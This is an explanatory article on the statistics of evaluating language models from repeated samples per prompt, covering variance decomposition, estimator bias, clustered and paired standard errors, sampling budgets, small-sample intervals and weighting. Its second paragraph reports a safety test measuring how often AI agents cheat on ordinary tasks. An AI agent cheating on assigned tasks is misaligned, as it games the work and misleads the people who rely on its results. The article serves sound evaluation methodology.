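# Combining per-prompt evaluation scores into one estimate for a model

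## What is being estimated: prompts, repeated samples and failure rates

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a model a set of prompts (questions or tasks, also known as items), grade its answers and report a score. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model can answer a prompt well on one run and badly on the next. Evaluators therefore often collect several answers, or samples, for each prompt. They then combine the grades into one estimate for the model, most often by averaging them. Whether averaging works depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and for some purposes the estimate stays wrong no matter how many prompts the evaluator adds.

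Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests on new models, has a typical example. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The published score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Two agents that would behave very differently in deployment could both get this score, one by cheating in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, and the other by cheating in 8% of the runs of every scenario.

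### The table of scores

An evaluation has n prompts and k samples per prompt. The grades form a table with n rows and k columns, and each cell holds a 0 or a 1. A 1 marks a failure unless stated otherwise. On a capability benchmark, a 1 usually marks a correct answer, but the mathematics is the same.

Each row i has an unknown per-prompt rate p_i, the probability that a new answer to prompt i scores 1. The evaluator sees only the observed rate, the share of the k samples on that prompt that scored 1. p_i depends on both the model and its settings, especially the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) repeated identical prompts under constant settings and found failures in every configuration. Failures became more frequent as the temperature rose, and the estimated rates kept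 shifting until more samples were collected.

The usual model of a row treats the k samples as tosses of a coin that lands on "failure" with probability p_i. The number of failures, X_i, then follows a binomial distribution:

P(X_i = x) = C(k, x) × p_i^x × (1 − p_i)^(k − x)

where C(k, x) is the number of ways to pick which x of the k samples fail. The observed rate X_i/k equals p_i on average and has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/k. For small k that is a lot of noise. A prompt with a true rate of 0.1 and five samples shows no failure 59% of the time, one failure 33% of the time and two or more the remaining 8%. Its observed rate is therefore 0, or 20%, or higher, and can never be the correct 10%.

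If the binomial model holds, the count X_i contains all the row's information about p_i, as *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes, so the order of successes and failures is irrelevant. The model requires the samples to be independent given the prompt. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times under each of two prompt templates, and they warn that caching or drift on a provider's servers would break this assumption.

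### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose a model gets 1,000 prompts with the true failure rates below, which the evaluator does not know. The last two columns show the results that five samples per prompt would produce on average.

| Prompts | True rate p_i | Failures in five samples each | Prompts showing no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 150 | 0.1 | 75 | 88.6 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 125 | 1.6 |
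| 1,000 | mean 0.04 | 200 | 890.1 |

The mean failure rate is 4%, which matches the 200 failures among 5,000 samples. But only about 110 of the 200 prompts that can fail do so in these samples. The other 90 produce no failures here, so the evaluator can't distinguish them from the 800 safe prompts.

### Variation between prompts and within them

Pick a prompt at random from the 1,000 and sample one answer. The variance of its score splits into two parts that add up:

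total variance = variance of the p_i + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

The variance of the p_i is the between-prompt variance, which measures how much the true rates differ from prompt to prompt. In the example it is 0.0124 (the average of the squared rates, 0.014, minus the square of the mean, 0.0016). The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is the within-prompt variance, which comes from the model answering the same prompt differently across runs. Here it is 0.15 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.026. The two sum to 0.0384, which is 0.04 × 0.96, the variance of a single pass/fail result with a 4% chance of failure.

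This split has several names in the literature. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) calls the two parts between-prompt and within-prompt variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls them data variance and prediction variance, while Zhou and colleagues use "epistemic" and "aleatoric". *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls them the variance of the conditional mean and the mean conditional variance.

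Repeated sampling reduces only the within-prompt variance. With five samples per prompt, the within-prompt contribution to the variance of a prompt's observed rate falls from 0.026 to 0.0052, while the between-prompt contribution stays at 0.0124. Between-prompt variation would exist even if the model had no randomness. Wang gives the example of a set of 100 true-or-false questions, where each question drawn has a 50% chance of being one the model answers correctly. Even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the number correct has a standard deviation of 5 from one draw of questions to another.

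Either part of the variance can be larger. Zhou and colleagues found that models got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for 79.7% of coding problems, and that for the median model about 74% of the variance lay between problems. Zhang and colleagues took 50 samples per prompt from four open models. They found that per-prompt rates were spread across the whole range from 0 to 1 on three benchmarks that demand harder reasoning, but clustered nearer 0 and 1 on easier school mathematics. In the 1,000-prompt example, only about a third of the variance lies between prompts, as expected when failures are uncommon and few prompts fail every time.

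### Four targets

A target is the exact quantity an evaluation is supposed to estimate. Four targets are common, and a table of scores can be ample data for one but nearly useless for another.

The *mean rate* is the average of the p_i, 4% in the example. It measures how often the model will fail if prompts arrive in the same mix as in the test.

The *spread of the rates* is the between-prompt variance, 0.0124, or a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. It distinguishes a model whose failures are concentrated on a few prompts from one that fails 4% of the time on every prompt, which would have a spread of zero.

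The *share of prompts that can fail at all* is the proportion with p_i above zero, which is 20% here. A developer who wants to fix every weak spot may care about this more than about the mean. It is hard to estimate because no practical evaluation can distinguish a failure rate of exactly zero from a rate of one in a billion.

Each of these three targets has two versions, one for the n prompts in the test and one for the wider population they came from. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two versions of the mean "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". In the 1,000-prompt example, the two are equal if the population has the same proportions of safe and unsafe prompts as the test, but the uncertainty about them differs.

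The last target, a *latent ability*, is a number for the model itself, inferred from its answers using a theory of how models and prompts interact. Item response theory (IRT), the branch of psychometrics that supplies such theories, developed around human exams. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies it to language models by treating them as test-takers, prompts as items and safe responses as correct answers. In the 1,000-prompt example, the latent ability has no value until somebody chooses a theory, and fitting one normally requires answers from many models.

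Most of these theories work in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A rate of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a rate of 0.1 has about −2.2, and a rate of 0.9 has about +2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding effects on this scale never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes the Rasch model, for example, as separating an overall model effect from item easiness. The Rasch model adds the two in log-odds. How much a given step in log-odds changes the rate depends on the starting rate. Adding 1 raises a rate of 0.5 to 0.73, but a rate of 0.001 only to 0.0027.

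The order of averaging and taking log-odds also matters. The 200 prompts that can fail have an average failure rate of 0.2, but averaging their log-odds and converting back to a rate gives 0.16. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), for example, averages an item's scores over many models and then takes log-odds to get the item's difficulty. Another problem is that a rate of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, and about 890 rows of the table contain no failures.

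### Bias, consistency and nuisance parameters

An estimator is a rule for turning the table into an estimate. Its bias is the difference between its average value over many repetitions of the evaluation and the target. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the target as data accumulate. Neither unbiasedness nor consistency implies the other. For example, using only the first prompt drawn gives an unbiased estimate of the population's mean rate, but the estimate doesn't improve as more prompts are drawn.

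The plug-in estimate of within-prompt variance is biased. It treats the observed rates as the true ones, putting each into the formula p(1 − p) and averaging the results. With k samples per prompt, this gives on average only (k − 1)/k times the true value. In the example, five samples per prompt would yield 0.0208 instead of 0.026, and adding more prompts would only bring the estimate closer to 0.0208. Zhou and colleagues use the standard correction, which multiplies the estimate by k/(k − 1). It requires at least two samples per prompt, because a single sample contains no information about how much the model varies on a prompt.

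A nuisance parameter is an unknown that the analyst must account for but has no interest in for its own sake. Whether an unknown is a nuisance depends on the target. A developer looking for weak spots wants to know the failure rate on prompt 317, but someone comparing the abilities of two models needs to account for that prompt's difficulty only to get the comparison right. In that comparison, each new prompt adds another nuisance parameter, and if the amount of data per prompt stays small, statisticians call these incidental parameters. Estimating them all alongside the target can make the estimate of the target unreliable, which is why *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of a widely used knowledge benchmark, avoids doing so.

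### More prompts or more samples

An evaluator can collect more data by adding prompts, which increases n while k stays fixed (at five, for example), or by drawing more samples on each prompt, which increases k. Many mistakes come from applying a guarantee that holds for large n to a case where only k is large, or the reverse.

As k grows, each observed rate converges to its p_i, and sensible summaries of the observed rates converge to the true values for those n prompts. As n grows with k fixed, the individual observed rates do not become more accurate. *Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2022) explains that only the observations on a unit (here a prompt) help to estimate that unit's own parameter, so the estimate's error does not vanish as more units are added.

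Suppose the evaluator estimates the share of prompts that can fail by the share that failed at least once. In the example, the true share is 20%, but this estimate averages 4.0% with one sample per prompt, 11.0% with five, 18.2% with 20 and 19.9% with 50. Adding prompts of the same kind at five samples each makes the estimate less variable, but it still averages 11.0%.

A better estimator can sometimes get round this. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a huge number of coins, each tossed twice, where heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each turn up a quarter of the time. Two tosses reveal almost nothing about a single coin, but the results together show that almost all the coins are nearly fair, because a mixture of lopsided coins would have produced more matching pairs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations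 of Parameters* (2019) traces the problem to Lord's work on psychological testing in 1969.

There is a limit to what the crowd can reveal, however. Tian and colleagues show that with k samples per prompt the counts depend only on the first k moments of the rates, meaning the average of p_i, the average of p_i squared and so on up to the k-th power. Populations that agree on those moments produce the same data, however large n is. With k = 2, the following three populations are indistinguishable:

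| Population | Mean rate | Between-prompt variance | Share that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example: 80% at 0, 15% at 0.1, 5% at 0.5 | 4% | 0.0124 | 20% |
| About 88.6% at 0, 11.4% at 0.35 | 4% | 0.0124 | 11.4% |
| About 93.2% at 0.01, 6.8% at 0.453 | 4% | 0.0124 | 100% |

With many prompts, one sample per prompt is enough to estimate the mean failure rate, and two are enough to estimate the spread of rates across prompts. The share of prompts that can fail generally cannot be estimated from any fixed number of samples per prompt, k, without added assumptions. For the full distribution of rates, Tian and colleagues prove that every estimator has an expected error above 1/(4k) on some population, where the error is the average distance the estimated rates would have to move to match the true ones. With five samples per prompt, this bound is 5 percentage points, which is larger than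 the mean rate in the example.

Economists face the same divide in panel data, where they observe many people over a few periods. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) explains that with few periods per person, they cannot estimate the person-specific parameters consistently but may still be able to estimate the target consistently. In *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models*, Fernández-Val and Weidner (2017) add that if the number of periods also grows, the inconsistency becomes a shrinking bias, which is easier to correct. They recommend using a method that works with few periods if one exists for the target.

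### What to do with the unknown rates

Methods for combining the scores differ in how they treat the p_i. Simple averaging doesn't require the individual rates, since the mean can be estimated without knowing any of them. A second approach estimates each rate separately, from its own k samples or as a parameter in a larger model, and then summarises the estimates. A third conditions on totals chosen so that prompt-specific effects cancel out of the comparison. The last treats the p_i as draws from a distribution and estimates that distribution instead of the individual rates. Latent-ability models express each rate in terms of an ability and a difficulty, and fitting one still requires choosing among these treatments for the difficulties.

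## The view that a plain average is enough

Many evaluators simply divide the total score by the number of answers. This average is hard to improve on if the target is the mean rate. It is unbiased with any number of samples per prompt, even one, and it converges to the population's mean rate as the number of prompts grows. It requires no assumptions about how the p_i are distributed, and its error bar can be computed from the same scores. When an average does mislead, it is usually because someone computed the error bar incorrectly or added weights to try to improve the estimate.

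### Why the average is unbiased

Let Y_ij be the score of sample j on prompt i. By the definition of p_i, the expected value of Y_ij is p_i. Expected values add up, so the average of all n × k scores has the expected value

(1/(nk)) × Σ (k × p_i) = (1/n) × Σ p_i

where the sums run over the n prompts. The k cancels, which leaves the mean rate of the prompts in the test. If those prompts are random draws from a population, each p_i has the population's mean rate as its own expected value, so the average is unbiased for the population too. Zhang and colleagues prove this second version without assuming any shape for the distribution of the p_i.

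The proof holds for any values of the p_i. They could all be equal, or half could be 0 and half 1. The proof also holds when the samples aren't independent, though the error bar requires independence.

One sample per prompt is enough because the average is linear in the observed rates. At k = 1 every observed rate is either 0 or 1, so most of them are badly wrong as estimates of their p_i, but the errors above and below cancel when added up. They don't cancel in the share of prompts that failed at least once. That share counts any observed rate above zero as 1, so extra failures on one prompt cannot make up for missed failures on another. As a result, it averages 11% in the 1,000-prompt example at five samples each, when the true value is 20%.

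### The size of the error

Draw a prompt at random and take k independent samples on it. The variance of its observed rate is the between-prompt variance plus the within-prompt variance divided by k. Averaging over n independently drawn prompts divides the whole by n:

variance of the average = between/n + within/(n × k)

Both terms shrink as n grows, so the average is consistent even at k = 1. In the example, the between-prompt variance is 0.0124 and the within-prompt variance is 0.026. The standard error (the square root of the average's variance) is therefore 0.62 percentage points with one sample per prompt and 0.43 with four. Unlimited sampling of the same 1,000 prompts would only lower it to 0.35.

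| Samples per prompt | Answers graded | True standard error | Standard error if all answers count as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.62 points | 0.62 points |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.43 points | 0.31 points |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.36 points | 0.06 points |

The last column shows the result of pooling the answers, which treats 4,000 answers to 1,000 prompts as if they were answers to 4,000 different prompts. The formula for independent answers then gives a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96/4,000), or 0.31 points. But four answers to one prompt share the same p_i, so if the test happens to include too many hard prompts, answering them again doesn't correct that. Pooling understates the standard error by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the between-prompt share of the total variance. Here ρ is 0.32, and the factor at k = 4 is 1.4.

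The factor can be larger. In the coding data of Zhou and colleagues, the median ρ was 0.744, so the formula predicts that pooling five runs would make the intervals for performance on new problems too narrow by a factor of 1.99. When they resampled whole problems instead, the intervals were 2.05 times as wide as the pooled ones, and 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to rank with confidence.

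The correct calculation, which is no harder than the wrong one, divides the standard deviation of the n prompts' observed rates by √n. This includes both parts of the variance without separating them, and it works at k = 1. Anthropic, in a summary of Miller's paper, notes that the open-source evaluation framework Inspect handles repeated samples this way through its "epochs" setting. Zhang and colleagues instead put the variance of the observed rates into the two-part formula as if it were the between-prompt variance. Since the observed rates already contain some within-prompt noise, this counts part of the noise twice. The difference is negligible with their 50 samples per prompt, but with five it would raise the example's 0.42 points to 0.47.

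Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get rid of within-prompt variance with less compute. Suppose a model's success rates on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every rate becomes 0 or 1. The between-prompt variance, which repeated sampling cannot reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. If the rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 instead, the mean also changes, from 2/3 to 3/4. Zhang and colleagues saw shifts of this kind in practice. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.5% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval when it always chose the likeliest next token, but averaged 71.1% under random sampling. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, it scored 24.8% with the likeliest token and averaged 29.0% under random sampling.

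For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests using the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the score, which eliminates the within-prompt variance.

### Prompts that come in groups

Prompts are often related. A reading-comprehension test has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage tends to get several of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such tests, a method from the social sciences. With s_i as the score on question i and s̄ as the overall average,

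clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. A pair adds to the sum when both scores fall on the same side of the average, and subtracts from it when they fall on opposite sides. If the grouping has no effect on scores, the sum is close to zero. If every question in a group always gets the same score, each group counts as one observation.

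Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. Standard errors fall with the square root of the number of questions, so DROP's questions carried about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, which has only three or four questions per passage, they were 0.51 and 0.46.

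The same formula also handles repeated samples if the analyst treats the k answers to a prompt as a group. If the prompts come in families, each family should be a group instead. A test like Gray Swan's, which has several variants of each scenario, therefore has 25 groups no matter how many runs the company adds.

### Comparing two models

A score usually matters in relation to another model's score, and here averaging gains a good deal of precision at no cost. If models A and B answer the same prompts, the analyst can subtract B's score from A's on each prompt and compute the standard error of those differences. The variance of a difference is

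Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is positive when the two models find the same prompts hard. Miller works through a case in which each model's rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models and no within-prompt noise. Pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Even so, a test would need about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

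Even on a large benchmark, some gaps between models may not be statistically significant. In a paper on *evalci*, a Python library for these calculations, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined a published ranking of nine models on the 14,042 questions of the knowledge benchmark MMLU. After correcting for the 36 pairwise comparisons among the nine models, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. A paired test could well have found some of those three significant, but it wasn't possible because the ranking gave only overall accuracies.

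Pairing also changes which kind of noise is worth reducing. Wang measured both kinds for every pair of models on many benchmarks and found that, in paired comparisons, within-prompt noise (Wang's "prediction noise") is typically larger than between-prompt noise ("data noise"). On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 sampled answers each, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per question would make the two equal and reduce the combined standard error to √2/6, or 0.24, of the original prediction noise. An effect about a quarter of the size would then be detectable. Averaging over five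 consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the two runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

Zhou and colleagues found that most of the variance lay between problems, which seems to contradict this result, but they measured one model's score, while Wang measured the difference between two models' scores. Some problems are hard for every model. This variation in difficulty is large in a single model's score but mostly cancels in a difference, while the randomness of each model's answers remains. The balance also depends on temperature. On the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval, Wang found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, though the total noise was about the same.

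Estimating the between-prompt and within-prompt variance separately requires a correction when k, the number of samples per prompt, is small. The variance of the observed rates overstates the between-prompt variance by the within-prompt variance divided by k, and adding prompts doesn't reduce this bias. With five samples per MATH500 question, Wang's uncorrected estimates of the paired data variance were off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

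Wang also warns that a higher average does not always mean a more useful model. Suppose model A answers every question correctly 10% of the time, while model B is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. B has the higher average, 50% to 10%. But if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers, A will eventually solve every question through repeated attempts, while B will still solve only half.

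### More prompts or more samples for the same money

Suppose each new prompt costs c_p to write and check, and each sample costs c_s to generate and grade. A budget C buys n = C/(c_p + k × c_s) prompts with k samples each. Putting this n into the variance formula gives

variance = (between + within/k) × (c_p + k × c_s)/C

Multiplied out, the only terms that depend on k are k × c_s × between, which rises with k, and c_p × within/k, which falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of samples:

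k = √((c_p/c_s) × (within/between))

In the example, the ratio of within-prompt to between-prompt variance is about 2.1. If a prompt costs $10 and a sample $1, the formula gives 4.6 samples per prompt, and the best whole number is five. A budget of $15,000 then buys 1,000 prompts with five samples each, for a standard error of 0.42 points. The same budget gives a standard error of 0.53 points with 1,363 prompts and one sample each, or 0.52 with 500 prompts and 20 samples each. If prompts are free, one sample per prompt is always best.

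Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula and apply it to their coding problems, where within/between was only 0.28. At that ratio, five runs per problem would be best if a verified problem cost about 88 times as much as a generated answer. They also calculate that infinitely many runs per problem would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one. These figures are for a temperature of 0.3, and repeated runs would probably help more at a higher temperature.

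Repeating prompts too often can add a lot of error when many other prompts are available. In Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, asking every sampled MMLU question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as first measuring the sources of variance and then dividing the budget between questions, wordings and repeats. Asking each question once worked until the questions ran out, after which a larger budget made no difference.

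Repeating some prompts also helps with the error bar, more than with the estimate. If the evaluator cares only about the prompts in the test, the between-prompt term drops out and the variance is within/(nk), which cannot be estimated from one sample per prompt. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, propose repeating a random subset. They took 880 coding tasks with five recorded runs each and estimated the average of all 4,400 results from 1,100 of them. Their method used one run of every task plus a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks, and counted how often the two runs disagreed, because few disagreements justify a narrow interval. Compared with picking 1,100 results at random, this gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

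### Intervals for small evaluations

The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent scores follows a roughly normal distribution. Many evaluations of advanced abilities have too few prompts for this approximation to be reliable. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests how badly the interval fails.

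They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which gave 80,000 data sets, and they repeated this five times. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores, also contained it less often than their nominal rate.

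The usual 95% confidence interval is less reliable when failures are rare. With a true failure rate of 4% and one answer to each of 100 prompts, the interval contains the true rate about 91% of the time. With 25 prompts, that falls to 64%. More than a third of 25-prompt tests would show no failures, and the formula would then give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%.

For a single model with independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacement intervals. The Wilson interval contains every rate θ that lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of the observed average. Because the standard error is computed from θ rather than the observed average, the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed rate is zero. The Bayesian method starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After S failures in n answers, the updated distribution of the rate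 is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval is its middle 95%. With no failures in 25 answers, Wilson gives 0% to 13.3% and the Bayesian method gives 0.1% to 13.2%. In the simulations, both had close to their intended coverage, while the older Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

Neither simple formula is right for grouped prompts or paired comparisons. In simulations of grouped questions, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The test favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the model it assumed. But when Bowyer and colleagues generated the data differently, its coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the CLT intervals.

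None of this is an argument against the average itself. Bowyer and colleagues accept the ordinary interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller recommends it for the same benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues do not give a minimum size, because it depends on the data.

### An 18.6-point gap between runs

Zhang and colleagues drew 50 samples per prompt from each of four models, which let them compare 50 complete runs of the same test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they found that a single run had a 20% chance of reversing the order of two models whose ranking was consistent across many runs. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.6%, but its best and worst runs were 18.6 points apart.

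Independent sampling cannot produce a gap like that. The total variance of a single score is 0.856 × 0.144, or 0.123. The standard error that Zhang and colleagues report with 50 samples per prompt, 0.68 points, implies a between-prompt variance of about 0.06, so the within-prompt variance is also about 0.06. The score of a complete run on these 1,319 problems should therefore vary with a standard deviation of √(0.06/1,319), or about 0.7 points. The highest and lowest of 50 draws from a normal distribution are on average 4.5 standard deviations apart, which makes the expected gap about 3 points. The same calculation for the other models, and for the harder knowledge test MMLU-Pro, gives a revealing pattern:

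| Model | GSM8K, expected gap | GSM8K, reported gap | MMLU-Pro, expected gap | MMLU-Pro, reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1 | 18.6 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Independent sampling predicts the gaps almost exactly for Qwen and Ministral. It fails on both tests for the two Llama models, so something must have shifted the scores of many prompts together within a run. Wang notes that the formula for prediction noise holds only if the randomness acts on each question separately.

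Ordinary differences in software and hardware are a possible source, but probably too weak. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that scores still varied between runs when models always chose the likeliest next token, so random sampling is not the only cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces some of the variation to rounding errors that depend on numerical precision and hardware configuration. *Dating the Model* (2026) measured how several such influences affected the same Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU. Changing the date in the system prompt produced a standard deviation of 0.78% of mean accuracy, and batch size, precision and type of graphics card each had a smaller effect. Adding a disturbance of 0.78% to the sampling noise on GSM8K would raise the expected gap from 3 points to a little over 4. Long chains of reasoning may amplify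 small disturbances more than multiple-choice questions do, but the amplification would have to be very large.

A fault in one or a few runs seems more likely. A wrong prompt format, a tighter limit on answer length or a bug in extracting the final answers could each lower the scores on many prompts at once. A single bad run is enough to create the gap, because the gap depends only on the two most extreme runs. Zhang and colleagues report the gap but not the 50 separate scores, which would show whether a few bad runs caused it. One run that lost 17 points would lower the 50-run average by only about a third of a point. An evaluator who had made only that run would have been 17 points off, with an error bar of about 1 point, because adding prompts does not reduce an error shared by all the prompts in a run.

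### Weights and missing answers

Weighting prompts by the precision of their estimates, as meta-analysis does when pooling results from many studies, fails when a prompt's samples all pass or all fail. The standard weight is one divided by the estimated variance. For a prompt with observed rate r, the estimated variance is r(1 − r)/k, which is zero when r is 0 or 1, so the estimate looks perfectly precise and gets infinite weight. In the 1,000-prompt example, about 890 prompts passed all five samples and would get infinite weight.

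A common fix is to add half a failure and half a success to each prompt before estimating its variance. This makes every weight finite, but the weighted average in the example converges to 1.6% instead of 4%. Prompts with no observed failures get about three times the weight of prompts with two or three failures out of five, so the weights depend directly on luck in the samples. More prompts of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 1.6%. *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables* describes this problem in meta-analysis, where adding studies of a fixed size makes intervals less likely to contain the true value.

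Meta-analysts have documented related problems. In *Bias caused by sampling error in meta-analysis with small sample sizes*, Lin (2018) found by simulation that treating estimated variances as true ones biased the results for odds ratios, risk ratios and risk differences, but not noticeably for simple differences in means. *Exploring consequences of simulation design for apparent performance of methods of meta-analysis* points to a relation between each study's estimate and its estimated variance as the mechanism. Precision weighting also understated the variance of the combined estimate by about 20% with 20 studies of 3 to 20 observations each, as Doncaster and Spake (2017) found in *Correction for bias in meta‐analysis of little‐replicated studies*.

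Even if we knew every p_i exactly, these weights would not be justified for estimating the mean rate. Precision weighting makes sense when every study estimates the same number, but prompts have different true rates. It gives more weight to prompts with extreme rates because their scores look more precise, whereas the mean rate weights every prompt equally by definition.

Unequal numbers of samples can give prompts unequal weights without anybody choosing them. Suppose that in the example the 50 prompts with a failure rate of 0.5 return only two usable answers out of five, because they trigger long answers that time out at random. Dividing all failures by all usable answers gives 2.6%, while averaging within each prompt and then across prompts still gives 4%. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* draws the same distinction in medicine, between weighting each group of patients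 equally and weighting each patient equally. The two averages can differ when the size of a group is related to its results. Standard regression software may use neither weighting. As *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* explains, a mixed-effects model with a random intercept for each group weights the groups by inverse variance.

But averaging within prompts fails if an answer's chance of going missing depends on its own result. If half of all failing answers time out and no passing ones do, averaging within prompts gives about 2.5% in the example, and dividing all failures by all usable answers gives 2.0%. More prompts won't fix either figure. The evaluator has to decide what a missing answer means. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, separate values that exist but went unrecorded from values that do not exist,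 such as the quality of life of a patient who has died. A result in a lost log file is the first kind. If an agent never finishes its task, its result may be the second kind, or the agent may have failed. Zhou and colleagues scored answers with no usable code as failures. When five requests for one problem returned nothing, they dropped that problem for every model, which changed no model's pass rate by more than 0.72 points.

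An evaluator can also create the problem by using early results to decide where to sample next. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) suggests running a small pilot on every question, then allocating further samples in proportion to how much each question's score varied in the pilot. This is Neyman allocation, a classic survey method, and it would be efficient if the evaluator knew the true variation. But with a pilot of two samples, any prompt whose two answers agree appears to have no variation and gets no more samples. Suppose the evaluator takes eight more samples on each of the other prompts and averages all the answers within each prompt. Most prompts with a true failure rate of 0.1 pass twice and keep an estimate of zero, so the estimated mean failure rate in the example is 3.1% instead of 4%, however many prompts the test has. The evaluator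 can remove the bias by giving every prompt at least one sample in the second round and computing the mean from that round alone.

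## Estimating each prompt separately and then summarising

A single average doesn't show which prompts fail, or whether the failures are concentrated in a few prompts or happen occasionally on all of them. Many evaluators therefore compute an observed rate for each prompt and treat it as the true rate. They can then draw a histogram of the rates, calculate their variance, count the prompts above a threshold, take a majority verdict on each prompt or score the model's consistency.

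Estimating each prompt separately works well with many samples per prompt. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 samples per prompt and used the separate rates to find errors in the GSM8K mathematics test. They selected problems that Llama 3.1 70B got right at most 10% of the time but answered fairly consistently, because a model that keeps giving the same "wrong" answer may be right. Eighteen problems met both conditions, and a manual check found that 44.4% of them were mislabelled or ambiguous. With only five samples, many sound problems would have been selected by chance, since a model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing all five attempts.

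### How noise distorts the summaries

In the 1,000-prompt example, four samples per prompt would on average produce this histogram:

| Failure rate | Prompts with this true rate | Prompts with this observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 902 |
| 10% | 150 | impossible with four samples |
| 25% | 0 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 26 |
| 75% | 0 | 13 |
| 100% | 0 | 3 |

Sixteen prompts appear to fail at least 75% of the time, although no prompt has a true rate above 50%. If a developer patched the model against these 16 prompts and ran them again, their failure rate would fall from about 80% to about 49% even if the patch did nothing, because the developer chose them partly on the basis of chance failures in the first run.

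The mean of the observed rates is still right, but noise biases the result once the evaluator puts each rate through a curved function f before averaging. For a smooth f, the average value of f(observed rate) on a prompt with true rate p is approximately

f(p) + f''(p) × p(1 − p)/(2k)

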